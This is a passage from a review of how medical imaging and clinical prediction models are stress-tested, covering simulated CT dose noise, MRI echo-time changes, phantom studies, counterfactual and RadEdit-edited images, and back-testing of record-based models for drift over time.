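When Santomartino presented the results, a 16Bit representative asked how often such changes occur in practice. She conceded that some were extreme but said that milder ones had also increased the error and the number of changed diagnoses. The milder changes are more worrying. Software can detect an upside-down hand and rotate it before the model runs, but it has no equally obvious way to tell that an X-ray is slightly too bright for a particular model.

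### Noise and radiation dose in CT

Editing a finished picture ignores how the scanner made it. In CT, a detector counts the X-ray photons that pass through the patient, and the count varies at random. If the expected count is N, its standard deviation is √N, so the relative error is √N/N, or 1/√N. The expected count is proportional to the radiation dose, which gives an approximate rule:

noise ∝ 1/√dose

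If a detector receives 10,000 photons on average, a single count will typically be off by 100, or 1%. At a quarter of the dose, the average is 2,500 and a count will typically be off by 50, or 2%, so the relative noise doubles.

The rule works best when the scanner uses filtered back projection, the traditional way of calculating an image from detector readings. Even then, electronic noise in the detector adds to the random variation at very low doses. *Hybrid phantom for lung CT* points out that newer methods suppress noise during the calculation, which breaks the usual relation between noise and dose. *Evaluation of Image Noise from Computed Tomography in an Organ-Specific Anthropomorphic Phantom* (2026) tested two of these methods on a GE scanner. Measured noise rose less than proportionally to the noise index, a setting used to control dose, and it rose more slowly with deep-learning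 reconstruction than with the older of the two. Cutting the dose to a quarter may therefore not double the noise on a modern scanner.

CT noise also has a pattern. The expected photon count for one X-ray path is

N = Q₀ × exp(−S)

where Q₀ is the number of photons sent and S is the total absorption along the path. Paths through thick bone have a high S, so few photons arrive and the image becomes noisier there, often with streaks. Random speckle added evenly to the finished image does not reproduce this. A better simulation calculates S for every path from an existing scan, lowers Q₀, draws random counts and rebuilds the image. *A comparative analysis of image harmonization techniques* describes an even more direct method, which adds the noise to the scanner's raw readings, but hospitals rarely keep those for long.

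In *Analysis of deep learning-based segmentation of lymph nodes*, Bloom, Mathai and colleagues (2025) simulated a range of radiation doses on CT scans from 61 patients. Simulation doesn't move the anatomy, so they could reuse the expert-checked outlines from the full-dose scans. They compared a model trained only on full-dose scans with one trained on all six dose levels. The noise column below is calculated from the square-root rule, and F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value.

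| Dose | Expected noise | Nodes missed, full-dose training (of 4,878) | False detections, full-dose training | F1, full-dose training | Nodes missed, all-dose training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 786 | 1,692 | 76.8% | 749 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 805 | 1,628 | 77.0% | 756 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 851 | 1,513 | 77.3% | 767 |
| 25% | 2.0 | 1,020 | 1,299 | 76.9% | 822 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 1,446 | 980 | 73.9% | 1,024 |
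| 5% | 4.5 | 1,951 | 766 | 68.3% | 1,278 |

At a quarter of the dose, the model trained on full-dose scans missed 30% more nodes (234) than at full dose, yet its F1 score was slightly higher. Noise made the model mark fewer nodes overall, so false detections fell as misses rose. The two effects cancelled out in F1, although misses and false detections are not interchangeable for a doctor looking for the spread of cancer.

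*The Effect of Simulated Dose Reduction on the Performance of Artificial Intelligence* (Erenstein, Krijnen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well networks predicted seven labels from chest X-rays simulated at half and a quarter of the original dose. Lower doses appear almost harmless in this test, as the AUC changed by less than 0.005 on average and never by more than 0.014. This is partly because the networks received X-rays shrunk to 254 by 305 pixels or fewer. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, and averaging 100 pixels with independent noise reduces that noise tenfold. A network that reads full-size images to find hairline fractures would not have this protection. The study also measured performance only by AUC, not by sensitivity at a fixed threshold.

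### Testing a product from the outside

A hospital that buys an AI product usually can't inspect the network or its training data. *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation* (Highton, Chong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that needs only the product's output and a few local scans annotated by an expert. The test software estimates the noise in those scans, removes it, and puts it back at a chosen strength by simulating fewer photons. It can also add a simulated steel rod to the spine, which causes streaks, or tilt part of the body as if the patient had moved between slices. Because the software rebuilds each image, a fair baseline is a scan rebuilt at its original noise level, not the original file.

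They tried the method on networks they had trained themselves. The table gives results for outlining the liver in 30 scans. The Dice score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well two outlines overlap. Each loss is a weighted average over the severity ladder.

| Network | Dice, unaltered scans | Loss from noise | Loss from metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D U-Net | 0.808 | 0.123 | 0.111 |
| 3D U-Net, varied training images | 0.862 | 0.128 | 0.106 |
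| 3D U-Net, narrow density range | 0.908 | 0.217 | 0.155 |
| nnU-Net | 0.962 | 0.061 | 0.070 |

The third network received scans clipped to a narrow range of densities around the liver's. This made the task easier on clean scans and raised the Dice score by 0.100 over the plain network. But noise pushes many pixels outside that range, and on noisy scans the advantage almost disappeared (0.691 against 0.685 for the plain network). A buyer who compared the two networks only on clean scans would not have discovered this, and a commercial product could clip scans without the buyer knowing.

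Highton and colleagues say that training on varied images made the U-Net more robust to noise. In the liver results, however, noise lowered the score by about the same amount with and without the varied images, and the network trained on them started from a higher score.

Robustness to one kind of image damage poorly predicted robustness to another. RetinaNet, a network that draws boxes around lung nodules, had a starting accuracy score of 0.709, which fell by only 0.001 with noise but by 0.228 with metal.

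The motion test accidentally showed some networks where the nodule ended. Highton and colleagues placed the break between slices at a set distance from the nodule, and these networks did better when the break fell right at the nodule's edge than when it was further away. They therefore recommend choosing the position at random. Their simulation also leaves out breathing and heartbeat, which distort individual slices. They cite a study in which radiologists judged motion artefacts severe enough to affect interpretation in 30% of outpatient CT scans.

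### Echo time in MRI

An MRI scanner disturbs hydrogen nuclei with radio pulses and records the signal they give off as they recover. For a standard spin-echo scan, the brightness of a tissue is approximately

signal ∝ PD × (1 − exp(−TR/T1)) × exp(−TE/T2)

PD is proton density, the amount of hydrogen that can give a signal. T1 is the time constant for hydrogen nuclei to realign with the main magnetic field, and T2 is the time constant for the decay of the measurable signal. These three are properties of the tissue. The operator chooses TR, the repetition time between one excitation and the next, and TE, the echo time between an excitation and the measurement.

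Suppose a hospital lengthens the echo time from 80 to 120 ms, and two tissues differ only in T2.

| | Tissue with T2 of 80 ms | Tissue with T2 of 160 ms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal at TE = 80 ms | exp(−1) = 0.368 | exp(−0.5) = 0.607 | 1.65 |
| Signal at TE = 120 ms | exp(−1.5) = 0.223 | exp(−0.75) = 0.472 | 2.12 |
| Signal lost | 39% | 22% | |

Both tissues get darker, but by different factors, so no single brightness multiplier can reproduce the change. Gamma correction reproduces it in this special case, because raising each value in the first row to the power 120/80 = 1.5 gives the second row.

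It fails when the tissues also differ in PD or T1. If the tissue with the shorter T2 starts with 1.65 times as much signal, both tissues have a value of 0.607 at 80 ms and look identical. At 120 ms their values are 0.368 and 0.472, and a boundary appears between them. Brightness, contrast and gamma changes cannot create this boundary, because they give pixels with equal values the same new value.

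A realistic simulation therefore needs separate maps of PD, T1 and T2, which an ordinary scan doesn't provide. In *Physics-informed brain MRI segmentation*, Borges, Sudre and colleagues (2020) used such maps from 27 people in an Alzheimer's study to simulate gradient-echo scans. This related type of scan depends on T2* instead of T2. T2* is a shorter time constant that includes the effect of an uneven magnetic field. They also used real scans from 22 people, each scanned with two protocols in one session. Conventional software gave brain tissue volumes that differed by 5% between the protocols, although nobody's brain had changed. A difference of that size could be mistaken for disease if a patient's two scans were a year apart.

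A follow-up paper, *The role of MRI physics in brain segmentation CNNs* (Borges, Shaw and colleagues, 2021), simulated scanner settings beyond those used in training. Echo times, for example, ranged from 2 to 20 ms instead of 4 to 10 ms. The team varied the settings for each of five test subjects and measured how much a standard network's estimate of white matter volume changed. On one type of scan, the standard deviation rose from 3.3% of the average volume inside the training range to 15.9% outside it. The Dice score, which measures overlap, fell only from 0.893 to 0.873, so reporting it alone would have missed most of the problem. A network that also received the scanner settings and was trained to give consistent results for each person varied much less, but its standard deviation also rose outside the training range, from 0.7% to 4.5%.

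Other MRI tests alter k-space, the raw record of coarse and fine patterns from which the scanner computes the picture. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (2026) describes a graded series of such changes for five models, each applying one kind of damage. Keeping only the centre of k-space removes fine detail, and a periodic disturbance produces ghost copies of the anatomy. Real movement also causes ghosts, but this disturbance doesn't model how a patient moves during the scan, so the paper doesn't call it a motion simulation.

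### Phantoms and commercial products

Scanning a phantom avoids having to simulate the scanner. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Evaluation of Four Deep Learning-Based CAD Systems and Manual Reading*, placed artificial nodules in a model chest in 60 arrangements, 169 in total. They scanned each arrangement at three doses and ran four commercial products on the images. Four radiologists also read the images, once as ordinary slices and once as a three-dimensional rendering. The table gives sensitivity, then specificity.

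| | Standard dose (5.71 mGy) | Low dose (1.76 mGy) | Ultra-low dose (0.15 mGy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferRead CT Lung | 97%, 89% | 96%, 80% | 88%, 66% |
| Siemens Lung CAD | 63%, 92% | 67%, 95% | 73%, 96% |
| uAI-ChestCare | 96%, 92% | 95%, 94% | 85%, 84% |
| LungDoc | 98%, 80% | 97%, 84% | 91%, 91% |
| Radiologists, slices | 82%, 89% | 73%, 82% | 62%, 73% |
| Radiologists, 3D rendering | 96%, 98% | 92%, 97% | 88%, 97% |

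Lowering the dose affected the products differently. At the lowest dose, InferRead missed more nodules and raised more false alarms, LungDoc missed more nodules but raised fewer false alarms, and the Siemens product, which started with much lower sensitivity, improved on both measures. A hospital planning to cut its dose could not have predicted these differences from results at the standard dose.

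The ladder is realistic but not perfectly controlled, because the lower doses also used a different X-ray voltage and the lowest added a tin filter, which changes the beam's energy. *Application of a pulmonary nodule detection program using AI technology* describes a cleaner design, in which the team lowered the tube current from 160 to 80 to 10 mA at each of two fixed voltages. They scanned each combination three times, which shows how much the results vary by chance.

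Chen and colleagues also reconstructed each scan from the same detector readings with a smooth and a sharp kernel, a setting that trades noise against edge sharpness. The sharp kernel cut InferRead's specificity from 90% to 66%, averaged over the doses. In real screening scans, *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules* found that the kernel affected an AI reader's sensitivity but not its specificity in judging whether a scan contained a nodule that needed follow-up. The two studies used different tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but they show that a phantom result for one product may not carry over to another product used on patients. Phantom nodules are also probably easier to find than many real ones, because they are smooth spheres in a chest that doesn't breathe.

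Phantoms can also show whether a controlled step, such as a given reduction in dose, has the same effect on images from different scanners. *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* (2025) provides 649 scans of one phantom, taken at five doses from 1 to 14 mGy on 13 scanners at eight Swiss centres.

### How severe is realistic?

A common objection to these tests is that the severity scale is arbitrary. "Blur, level 3" has no fixed meaning, and there is no way to tell whether it is worse than "brightness, level 3". The choice of steps can also change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A's accuracy drops by 0.02 at a noise level of 10 and by 0.30 at a level of 50, while model B's drops by 0.05 and 0.10. Model B is better if both levels are weighted equally (an average drop of 0.075 against 0.16), but model A is better if scans with the higher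 noise level are very rare.

Highton and colleagues deal with this by weighting each step according to how often that much noise occurs in real scans. In their lung dataset, the most common noise level was 4 Hounsfield units, the units of CT density. The weights were 0.221 at 10 units, 0.044 at 20, 0.006 at 50 and zero above that. With these weights, model A's average loss at the 10- and 50-unit steps is 0.027 and model B's is 0.051, which reverses the ranking. However, the weights come from past scans, and one purpose of the test is to prepare for a scanner that deteriorates or a protocol that changes. A hospital planning to halve its dose should look at the result for half the dose, even if such scans have been rare.

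Severity is easier to interpret in physical units, such as dose or milliseconds of echo time. Without such a unit, experts can judge whether an image is plausible. In Le, Paschali and colleagues (2026), *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation*, a radiologist reviewed all three severity levels of each CT change, and the middle level of one change corresponded to roughly half the dose. Even when images are plausible, separate evidence is needed to show that a model will fail in the same way on real scanners.

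Developers can also make a test too easy by training the model on the same changes the test uses. Islam and colleagues found that adding gamma, contrast and brightness changes to training improved robustness mainly to those changes, particularly in one of the convolutional networks. In Bloom and colleagues' study, training on all six dose levels cut the number of missed nodes at 5% dose from 1,951 to 1,278, but the same software generated the noise for both training and testing. The model may have improved on noisy scans in general or only on scans with that software's noise. Results from the study's second dataset don't show which, because the team tested the models on it only at its original dose, where they performed almost equally.

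The same question applies to bone age. In *Iterations on a Classic*, Horst, Erickson and Faghani (2024) set out to build a model that would withstand the kinds of variation that had made the 2017 winner fail. Training a model to read rotated hands correctly makes it more useful, but showing that it is robust in general requires testing it on changes left out of training, or on real images of varying quality.

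Finally, human readers may also fail on a badly damaged image. *Feasibility of AI-Denoised Ultra-Low-Dose CT* notes that at 5% of the standard dose, noise can make faint structures harder to see, whatever software is applied afterwards. Bloom and colleagues' experts marked nodes on full-dose scans, so some nodes counted as missed at the lowest doses may have been invisible to anyone.

Testing human readers on the same series of altered images helps show whether a model's failures come from the model or from inadequate images, but the readers' results also depend on how they view the images. In Chen and colleagues' study, radiologists found 62% of the nodules on ultra-low-dose slices but 88% in three-dimensional renderings of the same scans. The scans still contained the information, so the radiologists' poor result with slices would not have shown that a model missed the same nodules because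 of inadequate images. Even when an image is unreadable, a radiologist can ask for another scan, while a model without a quality check may return a negative result.

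## Generated images as stress tests, and whether they predict real failures

Simple edits can't fully reproduce how images change when a hospital replaces a scanner. A generative model, which learns to produce images from real examples, can imitate the change without explicit rules. It produces a counterfactual image, which estimates what the same patient's scan would have looked like on another machine. Such images are useful for stress testing only if models that do worse on them also do worse on real scans from that machine. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison so far of performance on the two kinds of images.

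### The same patient on another scanner

Their generator treats an image as the product of known labels, such as the scanner, and hidden variables that stand for everything else, including the patient's anatomy. An encoder estimates the hidden variables from an image, and a decoder turns them back into an image. Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning*, set out the calculation for a generator of the same family:

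1. Infer the hidden variables. The encoder estimates z from the image x and its true scanner label s. From z and s, the decoder predicts an average μ and a spread σ for each pixel. The part it failed to predict is ε = (x − μ(z, s)) / σ(z, s).
2. Change the scanner label from s to s′.
3. Decode again with z and ε held fixed: x′ = μ(z, s′) + σ(z, s′) × ε.

Roschewitz and colleagues kept the spread constant, which simplifies the last step to

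x′ = x + μ(z, s′) − μ(z, s)

The new image is the original plus the difference the decoder predicts between the scanners. If the decoder predicts a brightness of 0.40 for a pixel on the old scanner and 0.55 on the new one, a pixel of 0.43 becomes 0.58. Whatever the decoder can't predict carries over unchanged, including fine anatomical detail and possibly some of the old scanner's noise.

The generator can change much more than brightness. In PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays, some images from one of the two scanners have text printed on them, and the generator removes this text when it makes them look like images from the other scanner.

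### When scanner and disease are entangled

The generator needs a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. For mammograms, Stammel and colleagues assumed a single arrow from scanner to image. For chest X-rays, they assumed one arrow from scanner to image and another from the patient's recorded sex to image, with no link between scanner and sex. Neither graph includes disease, and the generator never receives a diagnosis. Signs of disease are supposed to stay in the hidden variables, which don't change.

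This works if the two scanners are used on similar patients. If sicker patients go to one of them, its images will differ partly because they show more disease, and changing the scanner label could add a shadow to a healthy lung. The tester would still count that patient as healthy and record a false alarm that the real scanner might never cause. This kind of imbalance exists in PadChest, where pneumonia was present in 6.1% of the test images from one scanner and 2.0% from the other.

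Disease can also affect how staff take the image. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) give the example of fluid around the lungs, which makes patients less mobile, so they are more often X-rayed lying down. A tester who asks the generator to add fluid must therefore choose between two reasonable images, one with the patient still standing and one with the patient lying down. Nearly all such generators also assume that no unrecorded variable distorts the relationships in the graph. Xing and colleagues think this assumption is probably false in real data, and observational data can't test it directly. Reddy (2022) says in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* that generating counterfactuals gets harder as confounding increases.

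### Checking an image that has no original

Developers have no real scan of the same patient from the new scanner to compare with the generated image, so they check three properties that *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) derives from causal theory. Composition means that setting the scanner label to its existing value should leave the image unchanged. Reversibility means that changing the label and then changing it back should restore the original image. Effectiveness means that after a change of label, the image should look as if it came from the new scanner.

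*Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a useless generator that always returns the original image gets a perfect score on the first two checks. To measure effectiveness, developers use a classifier trained on real images, and that classifier can be wrong. Roschewitz and colleagues' converted images fooled a scanner classifier 94% of the time on PadChest and 77% on EMBED, an American mammography collection.

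Editing an image to fit a new label can also change something else in it. Xing and colleagues compared four generators, including one of the type that Stammel and colleagues used. When told to add or remove fluid around the lungs, that generator succeeded in 99% of images, according to a classifier. But a second classifier still recognised the patient's recorded sex in only 77% of the edited images, compared with 97–98% for the other three generators. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reports similar side effects on race and sex in another kind of generator.

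### Generated shifts against real ones

Stammel and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on PadChest images from one scanner, made by Philips or IDC, and tested them on the other. They used three designs (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and a Vision Transformer) with three random starting points each, which gave nine classifiers per scanner and 18 in all. Each classifier faced three main test sets:

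- held-out images from its own scanner
- images from its own scanner, converted to the other one
- real images from the other scanner.

The real images came from different patients, so the team sampled them to match the first set's mix of age groups and pneumonia. The converted set had the same size and share of pneumonia as the real one. The equal share matters because the team measured performance by average precision, which summarises the precision–recall curve and depends on prevalence. For comparison, the team applied five simple changes (gamma, contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur) to the first set.

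The team repeated the experiment for recorded sex, training on men and testing on women or the reverse, and for sex and scanner together. On EMBED, the team trained nine classifiers on images from the Selenia Dimensions scanner to grade breast density in four categories, then measured their AUC on images from three other scanners. The correlations below are between the change in performance on altered images and the change on real ones.

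| Shift | Pairs of results | Correlation, generated images | Correlation, best simple change | Generated images gave the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, scanner | 18 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Chest X-ray, recorded sex | 18 | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 83% |
| Chest X-ray, both | 36 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Mammography, scanner | 27 | 0.69 | weaker than 0.69 | 96% |

Average precision fell substantially on real Philips images and rose on real IDC images. The generated images reproduced both changes, while the simple edits underestimated the fall and missed the rise. This is unsurprising, because making an image 50% brighter uses no information about the new scanner.

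Changes by recorded sex were smaller and less regular. They also can't be attributed to biology alone, because the generator alters anything that differs between men's and women's X-rays in the collection, which may include how staff took them.

### What the correlations leave open

A test can correlate highly with real results and still fail to identify the best classifier. Stammel and colleagues also report Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that a test puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. For chest X-ray scanners, τ was only 0.49. Eighteen results form 153 pairs, and 81 of those compare a classifier tested on Philips images with one tested on IDC images. If every classifier got worse on Philips and better on IDC, a test that predicted only those directions would order all 81 pairs correctly. Guessing the order of the other 72 would then give a τ of about 81/153,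 or 0.53.

So there is no evidence here that generated images can show which of several classifiers trained on the same data will handle a new scanner best, a choice a hospital may need to make. The result for recorded sex is better, because its τ of 0.70 is higher than the directions alone could produce, and at least 49 of the 72 remaining pairs must have been in the right order.

A high correlation also doesn't show that the predicted drops are the right size, because it would still be perfect if every predicted drop were half the real one. For the shift to Philips, predictions from the generated images differed from the real change in average precision by 0.017 on average, compared with 0.041 for the best simple image alteration. For the shift to IDC, the generated images did no better than blurring (average errors of 0.032 and 0.031).

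The generated mammograms underestimated the drops, most clearly for the Senographe 2000D, where the average error in AUC was 0.031, only slightly better than the 0.033 to 0.040 for the simple changes. Since tests with the simple changes had shown almost no loss, the real drop was probably about 0.04, and the generated images showed perhaps a quarter of it. If the minimum acceptable AUC were 0.03 below the original, a classifier could pass the generated test and fail on the real scanner.

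The generator had also learned from images from every scanner in the experiment, including the target, though not from images of the test patients. So the method can't predict the effect of a machine that has not yet produced any images. It could still help soon after a change, because unlabelled images accumulate much faster than confirmed diagnoses, as they did after the Scottish software upgrade.

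A small number of new images may be enough to adapt a generator already trained on another collection. Xing and colleagues adapted one with 5% of a new chest X-ray collection, and it successfully changed the X-ray view in 99.3% of cases, compared with 68.4% for a generator trained from scratch on the same 5%.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the simple changes. Each had one fixed severity for all models and shifts, and the classifiers had already been trained on colour changes and blur. The results are also not independent, because they share network designs, training procedures and test patients, so the team gives no p-values. The 18 results for chest X-ray scanners cover only one pair of machines, tested in both directions, and another pair could behave quite differently.

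### RadEdit: changing one finding with text

Testers sometimes need to know how a single feature of an image affects a model. For example, a model that seems to detect a collapsed lung may be detecting the drain that doctors insert to treat it. To find out, a tester needs X-rays that show a drain and no collapsed lung, but such images are rare.

In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) make such images with a diffusion model, a network that produces images by removing noise step by step, guided by a text prompt. They trained it on 487,680 chest X-rays from three collections. Because drains and collapsed lungs usually occur together, a prompt to remove one can also remove the other. RadEdit prevents this with two hand-drawn or existing masks. The prompt acts only inside the "edit" mask, which covers the collapsed lung in this example. After every step, the software restores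 the original content inside the "keep" mask, which covers the drain. The rest of the image can adjust slightly so no visible seam forms around the edit.

The team used RadEdit to test two classifiers trained on biased data. In the first classifier's training data, all the COVID-19 cases came from one source and all the negative cases from another. In the second classifier's, only 1% of images showed a drain without a collapsed lung. For each task, the team also tested a control classifier trained on more suitable data.

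| Accuracy | Original test images | Edited images |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, biased training | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, control | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Collapsed lung, biased training | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Collapsed lung, control | 93.7% | 81.7% |

Every edited image shows a patient without the disease, so accuracy in the last column is specificity. The biased COVID-19 model still flagged 94.5% of patients after RadEdit had removed the signs of COVID-19. If flaws in the editing had caused these false alarms, the control models should have failed too, but they mostly didn't. This is good evidence that the biased model relies on a shortcut, although an editing flaw may affect one model and not another.

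There is less evidence that the 17.9% is accurate. Rueckel and colleagues had already found that real X-rays with a drain but no collapsed lung lower performance, so the direction of the effect is right. But the real test set contained only 16 such images, compared with 628 edited ones, and 16 is too few to confirm the size of the drop.

RadEdit can also add findings to healthy X-rays to test software that outlines the lungs. When it added a pacemaker, the overlap (Dice) score fell from 0.974 to 0.850 for a model trained mostly on healthy patients, and from 0.955 to 0.873 for a model trained on more varied patients.

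An image editor that makes unintended changes can make a good model look worse than it is. The second model scored 0.939 when RadEdit added fluid to the lungs, but about 0.80 or lower when LANCE, an editor without masks, made the same kind of change. LANCE had moved the edges of the lungs, so the original outlines no longer matched the images.

### Looking for unwanted changes

RadEdit filters its results automatically. A separate network converts each image and its description into lists of numbers, and the software checks that both changed in a similar direction:

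score = (ΔI · ΔT) / (|ΔI| |ΔT|)

Here ΔI is the change in the image's numbers and ΔT is the change in the text's. Pérez-García and colleagues discard edits that score below 0.2, which removes those that don't match the request. They warn, however, that the network may be biased and that the score misses some of the flaws other editors introduce.

Human readers find more problems. Afaq and Raza (2026), in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, had two readers judge 240 RadEdit results without knowing which method had produced them. RadEdit made the requested change in 92.1% of cases and an unintended one in 7.1%, and 82.1% of the images met every criterion. About 18% of the images in a stress test might therefore be unsuitable. This matters little when a model's accuracy falls to 5.5%, but a lot when it falls by three points.

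Afaq and Raza also point out that an automatic check for changes outside an editor's mask will always measure zero change if the editor copies the original pixels there. The tester therefore has to choose the protected area independently of the mask.

Editing one finding in a medical image tends to change other findings that often occur with it. Zhou (2026), in *Beyond Target Scores*, gradually increased the fluid around the lungs and tracked a classifier's scores for 14 other findings, each between 0 and 1. With ordinary guidance, the median drift in these scores was 0.46, and findings that commonly accompany fluid drifted most. Penalising this drift reduced the median to 0.20 with almost no loss of control over the fluid. Part of that improvement may be artificial, because the same classifier guided the edits and measured the drift.

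General measures of realism can miss these faults. *Beyond Fidelity* (Kahaki, Webber and colleagues, 2026), from the US Food and Drug Administration, presents software that also reports the share of generated images that break at least one anatomical rule, for example by showing a cell shape that doesn't occur in the body. In pathology, *CPathOGen* (Rai, 2026) confirms that a generated tissue image contains the requested change before using it to test a model.

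### Other comparisons with known or real failures

Another way to validate a generated test is to plant a fault and see whether the test finds it. Xing and colleagues trained ten classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, with an increasingly strong false link between fluid and the X-ray view. They then generated a version of each image as it would look from the other view. The share of diagnoses that changed rose from 11% with no false link to 47% with the strongest, while the AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. Because some diagnoses changed even with no false link, a tester needs that baseline rate before attributing changes to one.

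Generated images might also help where images of real patients are scarce. *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (Watanabe, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for three skin-cancer classifiers, patterns of sensitivity across patient groups were similar on real and generated images.

Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, evaluated COVID-19 classifiers for chest CT on generated images, a small real test set and a large real reference set, divided by age and sex. Seven subgroups ranked in the same order on the generated images as on the reference set (a rank correlation of 1.00, against 0.61 for the small real set). The table shows the average error in the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of classification quality that runs from −1 to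 1.

| Subgroup's size in the small real set | Error, generated images | Error, small real set |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,500 images | 0.081 | 0.183 |
| 1,500 images or more | 0.178 | 0.070 |

Generated images were more accurate for small subgroups and less accurate for large ones. However, the generator had trained on 62,829 of the 87,798 images that the team later divided into the two real sets, so the reference was not independent of the generator, and the perfect ranking may not hold for new patients. The classifiers had not trained on those labelled images, so a hospital that had them could test on them directly.

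## Stress tests for models that use records and text

The simplest stress test for models built on hospital records is back-testing, which uses changes that have already happened. Developers pick a past year as a pretend release date, train the model only on data that existed by then, and test it on data from every later year.

Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, turned this idea into a procedure and a software package, both named EMDOT. They applied it to eight prediction tasks, using American data on cancer, COVID-19, intensive care, liver transplants and chest X-rays. The procedure has five steps:

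1. Divide each year's patients at random into training, validation and test groups.
2. Choose a release year. Train on the training patients from that year and earlier, and use the validation patients to choose the model's settings.
3. Test the model on the release year's test patients, which shows how it performs when new.
4. Test it on all patients from each later year. In 2006, a model released in 2000 is six years stale.
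5. Repeat for every possible release year.

Developers also have to decide how far back the training data should go. All-history training uses everything up to the release year. Sliding-window training uses only the most recent periods, which in EMDOT means the last four years (or four months for COVID-19). The window's data is more recent but usually covers fewer patients, so either difference could explain a change in performance. To separate the two, Zhou and colleagues also trained a model on a random sample of the full history, the same size as the window.

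### What a random split hides

Most developers instead mix patients from all years and split them at random, so the model learns from patients treated in the same years as the test patients, or later. In most of the EMDOT comparisons, the AUC from a random split was higher than that of any model a hospital could have had at the time. Only one of the 57 published papers covered in the appendix to *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* clearly split its data by time.

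A random split can also favour a model whose performance declines on later data. The table compares how well a small neural network and logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the inputs, predicted whether cancer patients would survive for five years.

| | Breast | Colon | Lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on a random split, neural network | 0.891 | 0.869 | 0.898 |
| AUC on a random split, logistic regression | 0.888 | 0.863 | 0.894 |
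| Years until logistic regression did better | 30 | 5 | 4 |

Complex models don't always deteriorate more over time than simple ones. Boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, outperformed logistic regression throughout for breast cancer and liver transplants.

Neither sliding-window nor all-history training was best everywhere. For lung cancer, AUC jumped in 1988, when the cancer registry added fields describing how far a tumour had spread, and many models got much worse in 2003, when it removed them. Sliding-window models trained only on the years in between had come to depend on those fields. All-history models had also learned from patients without them, and those trained after 1988 avoided the decline.

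With the national COVID-19 data, the sliding window did better than the full history at every model age. That dataset had 941,140 patients and few inputs, so extra old data added little. The full history did better on a smaller COVID-19 dataset from Pennsylvania, with 35,293 patients. The sampled history did about as badly as the window there, so the full history's advantage came from its size.

The performance of models for intensive care, transplants and chest X-rays stayed fairly stable. But the intensive care data left out the old record system, so the back-test could not reveal the shift that made the models of Nestor and colleagues perform worse when that system was replaced. The dates were also accurate only to within three years, which would smooth out a sudden change.

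Some datasets have no usable dates. *Identifying and evaluating barriers for the implementation of machine learning* used the switch to a new record system as a stand-in for time, which mixes the effect of the new software with the effects of everything else that changed.

Back-tests can also train models on outcomes that would not yet have been available for retraining in practice. EMDOT's cancer models learn from patients diagnosed up to the release year, including recent patients whose five-year survival was not yet known. *Machine Learning for Predicting 12-Month Survival after Liver Transplantation* has the same problem because it trains models on patients from 2007–2010 and tests them on patients from 2011. A stricter test would separate the last training patients from the release date by the length of the prediction period.

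### A back-test that measured beds

The EMDOT results cover ranking but not calibration. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) back-tested a model that predicts at triage whether an emergency patient will be admitted. They trained it on 133,814 visits to one Western Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017, then tested it on every quarter from 2018 to 2023.

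The average AUC in the later years was 0.875, slightly above the 0.860 for the training years. But calibration got worse, with the average gap between predicted and observed rates rising from 0.012 to 0.047. Calibration matters here because the hospital would forecast bed demand by adding up all the patients' predicted risks. The forecast was off by an average of 7.4 beds a day, or about 12% of the roughly 62 daily admissions. The worst quarter was the first of 2022, during the state's first major COVID-19 wave.

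Retraining on all earlier data reduced the average error to between 4.0 and 4.5 beds. Retraining every three months was no better than every six. Even with retraining, the bed error grew over the six years while the AUC improved.

### Simulating drift in sepsis prediction

Back-testing shows the combined effect of everything that changed, but researchers can try to separate the causes with a simulation. One simulation, for models that predict sepsis 24 hours ahead, used 112,972 encounters at four hospitals from January 2018 to January 2022. The researchers trained a baseline model on the encounters before a chosen date and divided the later ones into equal batches. After each batch, they retrained a copy of the model and tested both versions on the next batch.

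The first of three scenarios split the data in July 2020 to capture the pandemic. The second split it in January 2021 and was meant to show covariate shift. The third used the same date but trained the baseline on an old definition of sepsis (Sepsis-1) and tested it on a newer one (Sepsis-3), which is a concept shift. The table shows the AUC of boosted decision trees on the last batch.

| Scenario | Baseline | Retrained |
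|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 0.811 | 0.868 |
| Covariate shift | 0.853 | 0.874 |
| New definition, all past patients relabelled | 0.852 | 0.877 |

When the researchers added new patients without relabelling the old ones, the retrained model did worse than the baseline at most steps, because its training labels followed two definitions. Results for a recurrent neural network, which reads measurements in sequence, were mixed in all three scenarios.

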